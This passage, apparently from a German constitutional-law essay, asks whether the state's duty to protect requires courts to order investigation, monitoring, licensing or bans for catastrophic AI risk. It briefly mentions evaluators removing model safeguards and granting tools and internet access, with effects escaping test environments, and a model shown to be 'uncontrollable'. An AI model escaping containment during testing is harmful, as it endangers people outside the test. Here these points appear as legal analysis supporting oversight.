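The government could answer that the Hugging Face attack came before the AI Office had its powers, and that the requests for information show supervision is starting to work. The Court accepted a similar answer in Neubauer, when existing measures were on course to miss the 2030 target. The government's answer seems good enough for now. It will get weaker with time, because a state that misses an emissions target can make up some of the difference later, but it could not undo a pandemic. If the AI Office still depended on company blog posts in two years, I think the argument for a significant shortfall would be serious.

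### Does uncertainty give the legislature more freedom or less?

In a 2020 lecture, *Staatliche Verantwortung für KI-Infrastrukturen und Datensicherheit*, Martin Eifert accepted that the state has a duty to protect people from the risks of AI. But he argued that the constitution requires only that the protection be sufficient in its result, and that the legislature has even more freedom to choose the means when nobody knows how a technology will develop. He therefore advised restraint in deriving specific rules directly from the constitution and regarded the state's responsibility for innovation as mainly a political task. Eifert was then a law professor. He became a judge in the First Senate of the Constitutional Court in 2023, but we can't infer from the lecture how he would vote.

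There are good reasons for his view. A legislature that had fixed detailed AI rules in 2020 would have written them for systems much weaker than today's. Klaus points out that the AI Act would have been out of date in 2024 if lawmakers had not added rules for general-purpose models during the final negotiations.

The opposing argument is that uncertainty about irreversible harm calls for more care, which is the idea behind the special duty of care in the genetic engineering judgment and Neubauer. Freedom to experiment is valuable largely because a legislature can correct its mistakes. Parliament can change a badly chosen label for AI-generated pictures the following year, but if it wrongly assumes that a model cannot help to start a pandemic, it may not be able to correct that mistake in time to prevent one.

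The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the choice of measures and the other concerns how the legislature prepares that choice. Uncertainty is a good reason for a court not to decide between licences, audits and liability, but a poor reason for the state not to find out more when it can. Eifert's own account supports this distinction. He describes the spread of AI as an experiment that society is conducting on itself, and says that fundamental rights and lawmakers must keep it controlled. That control requires observation, and Eifert suggests considering public facilities for testing AI.

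It remains disputed whether the possible harm can ever be so grave that only one measure is defensible. Eifert's lecture deals with AI in general, and much of it concerns opaque decisions and systems that pursue their goals too rigidly, so it would be unfair to read it as an answer for catastrophic risks. In *Der Staat, der handeln muss*, O'Hara and Grosse-Wilde (2025) treat the climate order as the leading example of a trend towards making the state's duties to act legally binding. But they stress that recognising an interest does not yet produce a usable duty, because somebody still has to define when the duty applies and what it requires. The Court has not yet defined either for catastrophic AI risk.

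### The rights of developers, researchers and users

Stricter rules would restrict German developers and researchers, who could invoke the same defensive rights as the operator of a plant or a laboratory. Freedom of research is especially strong because the Basic Law has no clause allowing ordinary statutes to limit it, although the state may restrict it to protect life. Users also have interests at stake, since a ban could leave some patients less safe if their doctor relies on a model to read scans or their hospital uses one to find weaknesses in its network before an attacker does.

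O'Hara and Grosse-Wilde describe a similar difficulty with the retention of telephone and internet data, where critics accuse the state both of violating privacy and of failing to prevent serious crime. They note that courts can usually limit such duties by balancing the interests. For AI rules, the balance depends heavily on the measure. A request for test results takes up some of a large developer's staff time and may expose some of its secrets, which is easy to justify if the results might reveal a danger to thousands of people. An order to withdraw the model is much more intrusive and needs stronger evidence. Rules that a large company can easily afford may be too expensive for a university laboratory, which is a good reason to tie them to a model's capabilities and to allow exceptions for contained research.

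Testing can also endanger others. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* explains that evaluators often weaken a model's safeguards and give it tools and internet access to find out what it can do, so a test may have effects outside the test environment. If the constitution requires the state to have frontier models tested, it must also require the tests to be adequately contained.

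### Which measures could a court order?

A court could most easily require the state to investigate. The 1993 abortion judgment already requires careful fact-finding, and Kalkar requires every organ of the state to try to recognise dangers early. A complainant would have a good case if the government closed the new institute without replacing it and had no other reliable source of information, or if officials ignored a specific and credible warning about a model that people in Germany were using. The judges would not prescribe how many experts the institute must employ.

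A duty to monitor would go only slightly further. A register of serious AI incidents in Germany would serve the same purpose as the abortion statistics that the Court refused to let parliament abolish in 1993. The state could use the reports developers send to the AI Office, but it would need to add cases that hospitals and power companies discover themselves.

Parliament's duty to revise a law that has stopped working could then give the findings some effect. A threshold based on computing power, for example, may miss dangerous models once developers learn to train them with less of it. Germany cannot change the EU's threshold alone, but it can propose a change, share its evidence with the Commission and strengthen the rules for its own hospitals. As with aircraft noise, a court would probably intervene only if the old rules had evidently failed.

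A court is unlikely to order a licensing system for frontier models. The reactor cases do not establish a right to one, because parliament had already chosen to license reactors and the courts only applied the standard it had set. A complainant would have to show that audits, reporting duties and recalls could not provide enough protection even if the authorities used them properly, and the authorities have had only a few months to do so. The AI Act also leaves member states little room to require their own approval of models, so Germany would mostly have to seek a licensing system through EU legislation.

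A general ban would be harder still to obtain. It would affect every developer and user, including those whose models pose no serious danger, and people could still download models from abroad. The argument for a ban is stronger if it covers only a single model that independent tests have shown to be uncontrollable. But the Commission could already take that model off the market, so it would be more natural to demand that it use this power. The German Constitutional Court could not order the Commission to do so, though it might hold that the federal government had to pass on the evidence and press for action.
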